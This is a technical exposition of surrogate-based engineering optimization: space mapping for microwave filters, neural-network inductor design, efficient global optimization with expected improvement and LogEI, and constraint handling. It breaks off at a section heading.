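Bandler, Biernacki and colleagues (1994), in *Space Mapping Technique for Electromagnetic Optimization*, designed a microstrip filter, a pattern of metal strips that blocks a band of frequencies, with three adjustable dimensions. Both models were electromagnetic simulations, but the coarse one used a grid spacing three times as wide and took about 5 seconds per frequency instead of 70. The best design on the coarse grid failed the specification on the fine grid. Space mapping corrected the design with eight fine simulations, six at the start and two more to refine the mapping, and no dimension changed by more than 2.2 mils (thousandths of an inch).

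They then tried to raise the manufacturing yield, the share of filters that would still meet the specification if every dimension varied randomly by up to 0.25 mil.

| Design | Yield on the coarse model | Yield on the fine model |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse optimum | 71% | 0% |
| After raising the yield on the coarse model | 81% | 0% |
| Space-mapped design | | 9% |
| After raising the yield on the mapped model | | 24% |
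| After raising the yield on the fine model itself | | 30% |

The optimizer appeared to gain ten percentage points on the coarse model, but none of that gain was real. With the mapping, it achieved most of the possible gain. Each estimate comes from 250 random variations, so the difference between 24% and 30% could be chance.

In *Aggressive Space Mapping for Electromagnetic Design*, Bandler, Biernacki and colleagues (1994) applied the aggressive method to a harder problem, a superconducting filter with six design dimensions. The fine model needed about an hour of computing per frequency, and optimizing it directly had used weeks of computing without producing an acceptable design. The aggressive method reached a solution in 4 fine simulations at 7 frequencies each, or about 28 hours, while the original method had needed 13 simulations. The coarse model, a set of empirical formulas, had been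 far off, and correcting for its error shrank one gap between strips from 115 to 86 mils. A later account, *Space Mapping Optimization for Engineering Design* (Bandler, Biernacki and colleagues, 1995), gives 6 simulations at 15 frequencies for the same filter, which is still less computing than one detailed simulation of a single design.

The method's inventors reported these counts for designs on which it succeeded. Rayas-Sánchez (2016) reviews two decades of aggressive space mapping and attributes its popularity to its simplicity and efficiency, with the qualification that "when it works, it works extremely well". He also describes typical cases in which it may fail.

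### When several coarse inputs fit

Parameter extraction can have more than one answer. Suppose the engineer measures only how much power the resonator passes at 5 GHz. The power peaks at resonance and falls on both sides, so a coarse length of 28.1 mm fits the simulated 30 mm strip as well as 32 mm does. An engineer who picks 28.1 mm will conclude that the strip acts too short and lengthen it to 31.9 mm, which moves the true resonance further from the target, to 4.43 GHz.

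Multipoint extraction resolves the ambiguity by fitting several neighbouring designs at once. If $\delta_i$ are small changes to the fine design, starting with $\delta_0=0$, the engineer chooses the $z$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert c(z+B\delta_i)-f(x+\delta_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The coarse model must now reproduce how the response changes as well as the response itself. The engineer also simulates a 30.5 mm strip in the fine model and finds lower power at 5 GHz. In the coarse model, the power falls when the length increases from 32 mm but rises when it increases from 28.1 mm, so only 32 mm fits both results. This method requires an extra fine simulation.

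Fitting the whole frequency curve would also separate these two lengths, but the fitting program can become trapped in a local minimum. This happened with the superconducting filter, where the two models gave curves of similar shape with peaks at different frequencies. Bandler and colleagues shifted and stretched the coarse model's frequency axis until the curves lined up. They then removed the distortion in stages, adjusting the filter's dimensions at each stage to keep the match.

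Even with the right extraction, a full step can overshoot if the mapping is strongly curved. In 1998, Bandler's group added a trust region, together with a form of multipoint extraction. Echeverría and Hemker (2005), in *Space Mapping and Defect Correction*, give the step as the solution of

$$(B_k^{T}B_k+\lambda_k I)\,h_k=-B_k^{T}(p(x_k)-z^*).$$

With $\lambda_k=0$ this is the ordinary aggressive step, and a larger $\lambda_k$ shortens it. In the resonator example, $\lambda=1$ would cut the first step from 2 mm to 1 mm. The algorithm is designed to reduce the distance between the extracted input and $z^*$, not the fine model's objective. The trust region therefore makes the search more stable but does not ensure that it ends at the fine optimum.

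### When no coarse input fits

The coarse model cannot match some fine responses. If the real resonator loses energy and passes at most 90% of the power, while the coarse model ignores losses and always peaks at 100%, no length will make the curves agree. Extraction still returns the closest fit, however bad it is. There may also be no fine design that corresponds to the coarse optimum, in which case $p(x)=z^*$ has no solution. Echeverría and Hemker describe two alternatives for this case, which are to minimize the distance between $p(x)$ and $z^*$ or to optimize $c(p(x))$ as a corrected surrogate.

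Engineers in the early 2000s also made the coarse model more adaptable. Implicit space mapping adjusts coarse-model constants that the optimizer does not control, such as a material's dielectric constant, until the coarse model fits the latest simulation. The engineer then fixes the constants and optimizes the dimensions again. For the resonator, a dielectric constant $\varepsilon$ changes the formula to $150/(z\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, and matching 4.69 GHz at 30 mm gives $\varepsilon=1.14$. The coarse optimum moves to 28.13 mm, where the fine model gives 4.98 GHz, and another round gives 28.01 mm and 5.00 GHz. The value 1.14 compensates for the missing 2 mm and is not a property of the air around the strip, so the engineer has to adjust it again at the new length.

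Extra constants also make extraction less certain, because more combinations can fit the same curve. Output space mapping corrects the response rather than the inputs, for example by adding the remaining difference between the two models at the current design. In the lossy resonator, this lowers the coarse model's peak from 100% to 90%. Engineers can combine input, implicit and output corrections in many ways, and the review by Koziel, Cheng and Bandler (2008) treats the best choice of surrogate as a separate topic.

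### When the mapped design is not the best

Original and aggressive space mapping search for a design whose fine-model response matches the coarse model's response at its optimum. They stop when they find one, even if another design would perform better in the fine model. If no design matches that response, the one they return can also be worse than the best design available in the fine model.

Suppose one dimension controls two responses, and both should equal 1. The coarse model gives $(z,z)$, so its optimum is $z=1$, which meets both targets. The fine model gives $(x,2x)$ and cannot meet both. The coarse input that best fits $(x,2x)$ is the average, $1.5x$. Space mapping stops when this input equals the coarse optimum, which happens at $x=0.667$, where the squared errors add up to 0.222. The best fine design is $x=0.6$, with a total of 0.200. The stopping test does not detect that a better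 design exists, because it only compares the fitted coarse input with the coarse optimum.

Echeverría and Hemker call a mapping perfect if it takes the fine optimum to the coarse optimum, $z^*$. This happens whenever the fine model can meet the target exactly, as the resonator can. The fine response at the optimum then equals the target, so the mapping takes the fine optimum to the coarse input that best fits the target, which is $z^*$ by definition. The mapping is nearly perfect if the target is almost reachable, or if the two models give similar responses at their optima.

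Manifold mapping, which they introduced in the same paper, removes the requirement. It corrects the coarse response so that its slope, as well as its value, matches the fine model. In round $k$, the surrogate is

$$f(x_k)+S_k\,(c(x)-c(x_k)),\qquad S_k=\Delta F\,\Delta C^{\dagger}.$$

The columns of $\Delta F$ are the differences between the latest fine response and earlier ones, and the columns of $\Delta C$ are the matching coarse differences. The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which extends inversion to non-square matrices. The matrix $S_k$ therefore converts a change in the coarse response into the corresponding change observed in the fine response.

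In the two-response example, the search starts at the coarse optimum, $x=1$, with $S_0$ equal to the identity. The surrogate's minimum is at $x=0.5$, where the second simulation is run. Between these two points, the fine responses change by −0.5 and −1, while both coarse responses change by −0.5. The resulting $S$ makes the surrogate identical to the fine model, whose minimum is at 0.6. A third simulation confirms the design. Aggressive space mapping also needs three simulations, but it ends at 0.667.

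Echeverría and Hemker showed in *Manifold mapping* (2008) that if this iteration settles on a design, that design is a local optimum of the fine model, provided that the past steps have explored enough directions and the two models curve in similar ways near the solution. As with trust-region corrections, this is because the surrogate and the fine model have equal values and slopes there, so they satisfy the same first-order conditions for an optimum. However, Lahaye, Wurtz and Coulomb (2012) state that the guarantee requires gradients of both models and that approximate gradients can make the method diverge. Hemker and Echeverria (2006) had already added a trust region to make the method more robust.

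Whether an engineer needs the exact optimum depends on the job. Echeverría and Hemker judge the solutions from ordinary space mapping to be generally acceptable in practice. An engineer whose filter already meets its specification may have no reason to run more simulations.

### From circuit formulas to neural networks

Space mapping requires a coarse model with roughly the right physics. If the coarse and fine models differ greatly, the aggressive method is unlikely to converge, with or without a trust region. Hybrid versions therefore shift from the mapped coarse model to a linear approximation of the fine model when the mapping stops helping. From 2000, Bandler's group also used neural networks to learn the mapping.

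Other engineers replaced the circuit formula with a neural network trained on thousands of simulations. The network predicts a response in milliseconds and can represent parts that nobody has a good formula for. But a formula such as 150 divided by length stays physically reasonable at lengths nobody has simulated, while a network's predictions may not unless its designers build in that constraint.

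*HFORD*, the June 2026 work on millimetre-wave inductors, proposes a remedy for its "optimization illusion", the near-perfect match that disappears in the electromagnetic simulation, beginning with the training data. Random dimensions tend to produce ordinary inductors and leave few examples near the limits of performance, so *HFORD* draws only half of its designs at random. For the other half, an optimizer looks for dimensions whose predicted response is as far as possible from every response already in the data. The electromagnetic simulator then evaluates each of these designs, so a wrong prediction may waste a simulation but can't put a false result into the data.

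The optimizer searches over a compressed description of the inductor's response instead of over the inductor's dimensions. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, reduces the response curves to six numbers with a mean reconstruction error of 0.35%. Searching over these numbers favours curves that resemble those of simulated inductors. This safeguard is incomplete because the network can also produce smooth curves that no physical part could have, as *HFORD* acknowledges.

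A second network converts the chosen curve into dimensions. Like parameter extraction, this step has no unique answer, because several inductors can have the same response. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts their average. The average of a two-turn and a three-turn coil has two and a half turns, which the layout rules do not allow. *HFORD* instead uses a mixture density network, which predicts a probability distribution with several peaks. In simulation, the resulting designs had an error of 2.7%, compared with 12.9% for an ordinary network. The search penalizes a candidate if its dimensions break the manufacturing limits or if the network gives them a low probability. The simulator checks the final design, and if the design fails, the search restarts or continues with adjustments.

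The table compares the results for two parts. The inductor needed an inductance within 5% of 0.3 nanohenries and the highest possible quality factor (a measure of how little energy it loses). The transformer, two coupled coils, needed the highest available gain at 28 GHz.

| Method | Inductor: quality factor at 50 GHz | Hours | Transformer: available gain | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.88 | 29.26 | 0.79 | 42.34 |
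| Coyote optimization algorithm | 27.25 | 15.74 | 0.70 | 27.63 |
| Earlier learning-based method (a different one for each part) | 27.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 9.12 |
| *HFORD* | 27.54 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

In these two cases, keeping the search close to familiar responses barely reduced performance. The hours don't include preparing the networks, which took 5,000 simulated inductors and 10,000 simulated transformers, so the method saves time only if engineers reuse the networks for many designs. Reusing a network across shapes reduces the number of new simulations needed. For an octagonal inductor, a network first trained on a square one reached an error of 4.8% with 1,000 new simulations, compared with 19.4% for a network trained on those 1,000 alone.

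*HFORD* claims to have eliminated the illusion, but its evidence is a handful of designs whose simulated curves agreed with the predictions. It doesn't report how many designs failed the final simulation, or how often the same search failed without the new sampling and penalties. Its most demanding example was a transformer that had to match a power amplifier's input from 23 to 33 GHz. The networks supplied only the starting design for this transformer. The optimizer then adjusted the dimensions using full simulations of the transformer and its circuit, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point.

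## Expected improvement and other rules for choosing the next test, from 1998

Trust-region methods and space mapping use most of their high-fidelity simulations to test the design that the corrected surrogate predicts will perform best. Efficient global optimization (EGO), which Jones and colleagues published in 1998, also tests designs that the surrogate predicts will perform worse than the best one already simulated, if the prediction is uncertain enough. Such a design may turn out much better than predicted. If it doesn't, the result still helps correct the surrogate in a region with little data.

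EGO scores each untested design with a formula that combines the kriging prediction $\hat y$ and its standard error $s$. Engineers call this formula an infill criterion, while machine-learning researchers call it an acquisition function and the whole approach Bayesian optimization.

### Three infill criteria

Suppose an engineer wants to minimize a function and the lowest value simulated so far is $f_{\min}$. Three common criteria treat the unknown value at an untested design as a normal random variable with mean $\hat y$ and standard deviation $s$.

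The *lower confidence bound* is $\hat y-\kappa s$, where $\kappa$ sets the weight on uncertainty. The engineer tests the design where this bound is lowest. With $\kappa=0$ that is the design with the best prediction, and with a very large $\kappa$ it is the most uncertain design.

The *probability of improvement*, which Harold Kushner proposed in 1964, is the chance that a design reaches a target $T$ at or below $f_{\min}$:

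$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\hat y}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This criterion takes no account of how far below the target the value might fall.

*Expected improvement*, which dates from the 1970s, does. It averages the possible improvements on $f_{\min}$, counting zero whenever the design is no better:

$$E[I]=(f_{\min}-\hat y)\,\Phi(u)+s\,\phi(u),\qquad u=\frac{f_{\min}-\hat y}{s},$$

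where $\phi$ is the normal density. The first term is the predicted improvement multiplied by the probability of any improvement. The second is the value of the uncertainty. If the prediction merely equals $f_{\min}$, the first term is zero and the expected improvement is $0.4s$. At a design that the engineer has already simulated, $s$ is zero and so is the expected improvement, so the search has no reason to repeat a run.

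For example, suppose the best value so far is 10. The kriging model predicts 9.5 for design A, with a standard error of 0.5, and 11 for design B, with a standard error of 3. The last column shows B's scores if the model gives it a standard error of only 1.

| Criterion | A | B | B with a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound, $\kappa=2$ | 8.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Probability of a value below 10 | 84% | 37% | 16% |
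| Probability of a value below 9 | 16% | 25% | 2% |
| Expected improvement | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

A will probably beat 10, but by only 0.64 on average when it does. B has just over a one-in-three chance of beating 10, with an average gain of 2.1 when it does. Expected improvement therefore selects B. Probability of improvement selects A if the target is 10 and B if it is 9.

Expected improvement protects the search from the surrogate's errors only to the extent that the surrogate's estimate of those errors is accurate. With a standard error of 1 for B, every criterion in the table selects A. Expected improvement switches from B to A when B's standard error drops below about 2.4, so if the true value is 3, underestimating it by about a fifth is enough to change the choice.

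De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2019), in *Greed is Good*, treat choosing the next test as a trade-off between a good prediction and high uncertainty. They show that expected improvement never selects a design if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The same is true of the confidence bound, but not of the probability of improvement. With a target of 10, reducing A's standard error from 0.5 to 0.25 raises its probability of improvement from 84% to 98%, so this criterion can favour designs the engineer has little left to learn about. Some engineers weight the two terms of expected improvement differently to make the search explore more or less. The guarantee then holds, by De Ath and colleagues' formulas, only if the first term's share of the weight is between about 0.19 and 0.5, where 0.5 gives ordinary expected improvement.

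### How an EGO search runs

EGO starts with about ten simulations per design variable, spread evenly over the design space. The engineer fits the kriging model and checks it by cross-validation, predicting each result from all the others and dividing the error by the model's standard error. Each ratio should lie between −3 and 3. On the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test problem, one ratio was about 4. When Jones and colleagues refitted the model to the logarithm of the function, all the ratios fell within the limits. The predictions were still mediocre, but the standard errors now reflected their inaccuracy.

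The algorithm then simulates the design with the highest expected improvement, refits the model and repeats. It stops when the highest expected improvement is below 1% of the best value found.

In a one-variable example with five initial points, the surrogate's minimum was at $x=2.8$, close to a local minimum of the true function. Expected improvement had two peaks, at 2.8 and 8.3. EGO tested 2.8 first because that peak was higher. That test removed most of the uncertainty there, and expected improvement was then highest at 8.8, on the unexplored side.

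| Test function | Variables | Initial runs | Runs when EGO stopped | Error when it stopped | Runs needed for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 21 | 28 | 0.2% | 28 |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 21 | 32 | 0.1% | 32 |
| Hartman 3 | 3 | 33 | 34 | 1.7% | 35 |
| Hartman 6 | 6 | 65 | 84 | 1.9% | 121 |

EGO stopped too soon on both Hartman functions. Jones and colleagues give two reasons: the standard error is slightly too small because the formula treats estimated parameters as known, and expected improvement measures the gain from only one more run, not from all the runs that could follow. When they required the 1% test to hold twice in a row, the errors fell to 0.5% and 0.6%.

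### A misleading first sample

The standard error can be much further off than that, as Jones showed in his 2001 comparison. Methods 1 and 2 repeatedly test the minimum of the surrogate, and Methods 3 to 5 use the three infill criteria. He ran them on Test Function 4, a function of one variable whose initial points make it look smooth and almost quadratic. Kriging therefore gives very small standard errors everywhere, including in the gap between the first two points, where the global minimum lies.

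| Method | Rule | Result on Test Function 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lower confidence bound, $\kappa=5$ | Never returns to the right region |
| 4 | Probability of improvement, target 25% better | Reaches the right valley by the 11th round |
| 4 | The same, target 1% better | Still searching locally after 11 rounds |
| Enhanced 4 | The same, 27 targets at once | Reaches the right valley after 10 evaluations |
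| 5 | Expected improvement | Reaches the right valley, but slowly |
| 6 | One-stage, minimum value known | Reaches the right valley after 12 evaluations |
| 7 | One-stage, minimum value unknown | Reaches the right valley after 15 evaluations |

Even a bound five standard errors below the prediction is close to the prediction when the standard errors are tiny. After two more runs, the model shows more variation and the standard errors grow. Between the first two points, however, the bound stays above the best value found, so Method 3 permanently rules out that region. Later versions of the criterion avoid this by letting the multiplier $\kappa$ grow during the search.

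Method 4 can escape a local valley because repeated runs around the best design shrink the standard error there, and a large further gain eventually becomes less likely in that area than elsewhere. How soon this happens depends on the target, and with a target of only a 1% gain, the search must almost exhaust the valley first. The enhanced version removes the need to choose a single target. It finds the best candidate for each of 27 targets, groups candidates that lie close together and tests one from each group. On this function it runs one to three simulations per round, which an engineer with several computers can run in parallel.

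Expected improvement needs no target, but small standard errors cause the same problem. Only designs close to the current best have a noticeable expected improvement, so the algorithm samples that area almost exhaustively before searching elsewhere.

Jones also gives an extreme case in which every initial point falls on a crest of a sine wave, so all the results equal 1. Kriging then estimates the function's variance as zero, which makes expected improvement zero everywhere. EGO would stop at once and report a minimum of 1, although the true minimum is −1.

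He traces these failures to a common cause. Methods 3 to 5 have two stages: they estimate the kriging parameters from the data, and then they choose a design as if the estimates were true. A one-stage method doesn't fix the parameters first. In Method 6, the engineer names a goal $f^*$ and asks, for each candidate $x^*$, how plausible the existing data would be if the function passed through $(x^*,f^*)$. In the kriging notation used earlier, passing through that point changes the expected results and their correlations to

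$$m=\mathbf 1\mu+r\,(f^*-\mu),\qquad C=R-rr' .$$

For each $x^*$, the algorithm chooses the kriging parameters that maximize the likelihood of the data $y$ with this mean and correlation matrix. It then tests the $x^*$ with the highest likelihood. A candidate has a low likelihood if the function would have to change abruptly to pass through both the data and the goal. In the sine example, a goal of −1 rules out a flat function, so the estimated variance can no longer be zero.

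The table makes Method 6 look better than it would in practice, because Jones set the goal to the true minimum, which an engineer would not know. Method 7 tries many goals below the best value so far. It needed five more evaluations than the enhanced Method 4, but it can also cope with data as misleading as the crests. Both one-stage methods require heavy computation with kriging, because every candidate needs its own parameter fit. Hans-Martin Gutmann's 2001 version is easier to compute because it uses splines with no parameters to estimate. Jones favoured the enhanced Method 4 and the one-stage methods over expected improvement, but his evidence was mainly a few small examples, and Test Function 4 was designed to be deceptive.

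### What a guarantee of global convergence requires

Method 3 can rule out regions permanently, so by the theorem of Törn and Žilinskas it can't guarantee finding the global optimum. Suppose a search never tests a point inside some small interval. Two continuous functions can be identical outside that interval while one has a deep, narrow valley inside it. The search gets the same results on both, so it makes the same choices and misses the valley.

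Marco Locatelli proved in 1997 that a one-dimensional search by expected improvement comes close to every design under certain assumptions, and Gutmann proved the same for Kushner's original method. Jones and colleagues conjectured that the same holds for EGO, provided no estimated $\theta_h$ approaches zero. When $\theta_h$ is zero, the model treats variable $h$ as irrelevant, so varying it doesn't change the expected improvement.

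Adam Bull's *Convergence Rates of Efficient Global Optimization Algorithms* (2011) showed that whether expected improvement finds the minimum can depend on how the kriging model's parameters are set. If the engineer fixes them in advance and the function is as smooth as the model assumes, the search converges to the minimum at a rate Bull calculated. But engineers normally estimate the parameters from the data as they go, and Bull proved that with the standard estimates, the search may never find the minimum of some functions. He proposed other estimates that restore the guarantee of convergence.

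Even a valid convergence guarantee is little help in predicting how a short search will perform. To test a design close to every possible one, within 10% of the range of each variable, an engineer needs 25 runs with two variables and almost ten million with ten. When only a few hundred runs are possible, experiments are a better guide than convergence proofs.

### Does exploration pay?

In *Expected Improvement versus Predicted Value in Surrogate-Based Optimization*, Rehbach, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020) compared expected improvement with the simplest rule, which is to test the design with the best prediction. They ran both rules with the same kriging software on 24 standard test functions. Each search had 300 evaluations, including ten initial ones, and they repeated each search on 15 shifted or rotated copies of the function. The table shows the number of functions on which one rule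 was significantly better than the other.

| Variables | Expected improvement better | Plain prediction better | When expected improvement moved ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 at the end | 3 at the end | After about 70 evaluations |
| 3 | More than 8 at the end | Up to 5, early in the search | After about 85 |
| 5 | 3 at the end | Up to 7 | After about 200, on some functions |
| 10 | 2, for a few evaluations only | 9 | Not within 300 |

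With two or three variables, the plain prediction improved faster at first but often got stuck in a local minimum, which seldom happened with ten variables. To find out why, Rehbach and colleagues measured how far each new design was from the nearest one already tested. On the functions with few variables, the plain prediction soon produced near-duplicates of tested designs, while expected improvement kept taking larger steps. With more variables, the difference between the two rules shrank. De Ath and colleagues had suggested that this happens because the surrogate is so inaccurate in a large space that its predicted optimum is often far from the true one, so testing it explores the space by accident.

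Rehbach and colleagues recommend expected improvement for problems with up to three variables and the plain prediction for those with five or more, unless the engineer knows that the function has many valleys and little overall structure. But of the 24 software packages they examined, 15 used expected improvement by default and 3 used the plain prediction.

In the experiment, the plain-prediction search verified every design it proposed and refitted the model each time, so a false optimum used up one run and then disappeared. The result is therefore not evidence that an engineer can trust a surrogate's optimum. The experiment also differed from EGO as its inventors described it. With ten variables, EGO would have started with about 100 designs instead of ten, and the engineer would have checked the standard errors before relying on them. A model fitted to ten points in ten dimensions has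 little basis for estimating its own error. It is unclear how much a larger first sample would have helped expected improvement.

De Ath and colleagues propose a compromise called ε-greedy. The search usually tests the design with the best prediction, but with a small probability ε it picks a random one instead. In one version, the random design can come from anywhere in the space. This exploration doesn't depend on the standard error, so a misleading first sample can't stop it, and if the search runs long enough it will come close to every design. In the other version, the random design comes from those with the best trade-offs between prediction and uncertainty, so exploration depends on the standard error again. On ten test problems with one to ten variables, the ε-greedy rules were generally at least as good as expected improvement and the confidence bound, and did better on the larger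 problems. The pattern was the same in a fluid-dynamics design problem and a robotics problem.

A more recent comparison also found that EGO does poorly with many variables. Ahmad and Karimi (2026), in *Surrogate-based Optimization via Clustering for Box-Constrained Problems*, tested their own method and 16 others on 52 functions, allowing most of them 100 evaluations per variable. A method succeeded on a function if its median run came within 1% of the minimum value. The table gives the number of successes for five of the methods.

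| Method | Up to 4 variables (40 functions) | 5 to 10 variables (12 functions) |
|---|---|---|
| EGO | 22 | 1 |
| Gutmann's one-stage method | 27 | Not run |
| BADS, a local direct search with a kriging-based step | 26 | 7 |
| Multilevel coordinate search, which divides the space into boxes | 27 | 7 |
| Ahmad and Karimi's method with kriging | 28 | 6 |

Ahmad and Karimi's method adds up to three designs per round: the surrogate's minimum, a point in a large gap between clusters of tested designs, and a point near the best design so far. Like the first ε-greedy version, it explores without using a standard error. It came joint first, but because Ahmad and Karimi designed it, the more informative result is that two older methods also did far better than EGO on the larger functions. EGO was also slow, taking more than four hours of computing per run with ten variables, even though the test functions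 took almost no time.

### Expected improvement rounded to zero

EGO's poor record may be partly due to how it searches for the design with the highest expected improvement, rather than to the criterion itself. This search is an optimization problem in its own right. Jones and colleagues noted in 1998 that expected improvement is almost zero, and therefore flat, over large areas. For this reason, they considered ordinary searches from several starting points unreliable and used a branch-and-bound algorithm, which can prove that it has found the maximum. It was too slow to finish on the six-variable function, so they stopped it early. Much of the later software went back to following the gradient uphill from several starting points.

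In 2023, Sebastian Ament and colleagues showed how often this fails. Suppose the best value so far is 10, and a design has a prediction of 12 with a standard error of 0.05. The prediction is 40 standard errors worse than the best value, so the expected improvement is about $10^{-352}$. Standard computer arithmetic can't represent a positive number that small and returns zero. It also returns zero for a neighbouring design with a better prediction of 11.95. A search that starts there has a gradient of zero, which gives it no direction to follow.

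Their remedy, LogEI, computes the logarithm directly:

$$\log E[I]=\log s+\log\big(\phi(u)+u\,\Phi(u)\big).$$

The two designs now score −811 and −772, so the search can move towards the second. Taking the logarithm after computing expected improvement would not work, because the computer would already have rounded it to zero. The program therefore needs a special formula for the last term when $u$ is very negative.

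Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the designs, so LogEI and expected improvement have the same maximum. Any difference in their results comes from how well the software finds that maximum. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) reports that LogEI significantly outperforms ordinary expected improvement, and distinguishes two possible reasons, the more stable arithmetic and the change in the gradients that the search follows.

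*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds that the flat areas grow with the number of variables. Expected improvement also did worst in the comparisons above when there were many variables. The plain prediction avoids this problem because it isn't close to zero over most of the space. Rehbach and colleagues published their results three years before LogEI, and they maximized both criteria with an evolutionary search, which doesn't use gradients but still gets no guidance from a flat area. Their experiment therefore can't separate the value of exploration from the difficulty of maximizing expected improvement. Repeating it with LogEI and a larger first sample would help settle the dispute.

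Two widely used optimization packages, BoTorch and Optuna, now include LogEI. *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) points out that a third, SMAC3, uses the same name for a different criterion, which is ordinary expected improvement for a surrogate fitted to the logarithm of the objective. *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on manufacturing processes, describes LogEI as a robust and stable alternative to the original expected improvement.

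Drug designers use a version that selects several tests at once. In *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026), the program uses the kriging model to draw many possible sets of results for a batch of molecules. It calculates how far the best molecule in each set would beat the current record, then averages these improvements. Adding a nearly identical molecule barely raises the batch's score, so a good batch contains different ones. The paper uses the logarithmic form because possible improvements become very small late in a search, when the surrogate is accurate.

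### Choosing a test and choosing a design

An infill criterion chooses the next design to test, which may not be the best design to recommend at the end. *Thinking inside the box* (2022) connects the two choices by interpreting $f_{\min}$ as the result engineers would get if they stopped now and recommended the best design they had tested. Expected improvement is then the average gain in that result from one more run. If the run turns out badly, the engineer loses only that run and can still recommend the earlier design. It therefore makes sense to test B, even though its prediction of 11 is worse than the 10 already in hand.

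The calculation assumes that the engineer will recommend only a tested design. Another criterion, the *knowledge gradient*, drops this assumption. It measures how much a run is expected to improve the best prediction across all designs, tested or not. Suppose that A, B and the current best are the only options and that the errors at A and B are unrelated. Without further runs, the engineer would recommend A, at a predicted 9.5. Testing A improves the expected result by only 0.04, because the run changes the recommendation only if A turns out worse than 10. Testing B improves it by 0.59. The knowledge gradient therefore favours B much more strongly than expected improvement does.

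*Entropy search* selects the run that should most reduce the uncertainty about where the optimum lies, even if the tested design is unlikely to be good. Julien Villemonteix and colleagues proposed a criterion of this kind in 2009. Such criteria are more useful when tests are noisy, because the best observed value may then be partly due to luck. *Thinking inside the box* reports that more sophisticated criteria outperform expected improvement on noisy problems and on functions with many valleys.

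When a simulation is deterministic, an engineer who recommends only tested designs already knows the final design's simulated value and how far the surrogate's prediction was from it. Surrogate error can still waste runs or hide a better design. The knowledge gradient gives up this certainty by allowing the engineer to recommend an untested design. If the engineer recommends A untested, its predicted value of 9.5 is only as reliable as the kriging model, so the optimizer's curse can return.

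Using an infill criterion to make the recommendation would be worse still. With $\kappa=2$, the lower confidence bound for B is 5, which justifies simulating B but is a very poor forecast of its performance. An engineer with no runs left could instead add two standard errors to each prediction. This gives 10.5 for A and 17 for B, both higher than the tested design's value of 10, so the engineer would recommend the tested design.

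## Designs wrongly predicted to be feasible, from 1998

Most engineering problems have limits, called constraints, as well as a goal. For example, a bracket should be as light as possible, but the stress in it must stay below the metal's limit. A design that meets every constraint is feasible. If the stress comes from a slow simulation, the engineer fits a separate surrogate to it. Errors in that surrogate can do more harm than errors in the predicted weight, because a bracket whose stress is 5% over the limit is unusable, while one that is 5% heavier than predicted is only disappointing.

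Surrogate errors can easily lead to constraint violations because the best design usually lies exactly on a limit. For example, an optimizer minimizing a bracket's weight usually keeps removing metal until the predicted stress reaches the limit. *Online Selection of Surrogate Models for Constrained Black-Box Optimization* (Bagheri, Konen and Bäck, 2016) lists 24 standard test problems, 13 of which have only inequality constraints. In 10 of those 13, at least one constraint is active, meaning that the optimum lies on its boundary.

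### The odds at the boundary

If a surrogate's errors are symmetric, a design that lies exactly on the predicted boundary violates the true limit about half the time. With several active constraints and independent errors, the chance of meeting all of them is the product of the individual chances. Engineers can improve the odds with a safety margin that keeps the prediction a set number of standard errors inside the limit. A margin of 1.645 standard errors gives a 95% chance of meeting one constraint if the errors are normal.

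| Active constraints | Test problems with this many | Chance of feasibility, no margin | Chance with a margin of 1.645 on each | Margin needed for a 95% chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 95% | 1.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 90% | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 6% | 81% | 2.23 |
| 6 | 4 | 2% | 74% | 2.39 |

These odds apply to a design chosen without regard to the errors. An optimizer tends to select designs whose stress the surrogate underestimates, because lighter designs appear feasible there. Suppose a group of designs are lighter than the best feasible one, but each exceeds the stress limit by one standard error. With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, each has only a 0.4% chance of appearing feasible. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears feasible is 34% in a search through 100 such designs and 98% in a search through 1,000.

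A correct Bayesian model would already account for this selection, but an engineer can't count on having one when the surrogate is fitted to a few dozen simulations.

### Probability of feasibility

Schonlau, Welch and Jones extended efficient global optimization to constraints in *Global Versus Local Search in Constrained Optimization of Computer Models* (1998). The engineer fits a kriging model to each constraint as well as to the objective. If constraint $j$ requires $g_j(x)\le 0$, and its model predicts $\hat g_j$ with standard error $s_j$, the chance that design $x$ meets it is $\Phi(-\hat g_j/s_j)$. The infill criterion multiplies these chances by the expected improvement, the average gain over the best feasible design so far:

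$$E[I(x)]\;\prod_j \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\hat g_j(x)}{s_j(x)}\right).$$

If the errors of all the models are independent, the expected improvement multiplied by the probability of feasibility is the average improvement, with infeasible designs counted as zero. Until the search finds a feasible design, there is nothing to improve on, so engineers usually maximize the probability of feasibility alone.

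The criterion works poorly near the boundary, where the optimum usually is. Suppose design C lies on four predicted boundaries and has an expected improvement of 1.0, while design D lies 1.5 standard errors inside all four and has an expected improvement of 0.1. C scores $1.0\times 0.5^4=0.063$ and D scores $0.1\times 0.933^4=0.076$, so the search tests D. As tests near the boundary reduce the standard errors, the predicted probability of feasibility rises for designs just inside it and the search can move closer, but this can take many simulations.

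The criterion also does not count the information that an infeasible result would provide about the boundary. In 2013, Alkis Gotovos and colleagues proposed choosing tests by how uncertain their outcomes were, to locate the feasible region.

An understated standard error causes the opposite problem. A prediction of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.25 gives a 98% chance of feasibility, but if the correct standard error is 1, the chance is only 69%. In a search that verifies each design, the mistake wastes only one simulation.

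### Conservative surrogates

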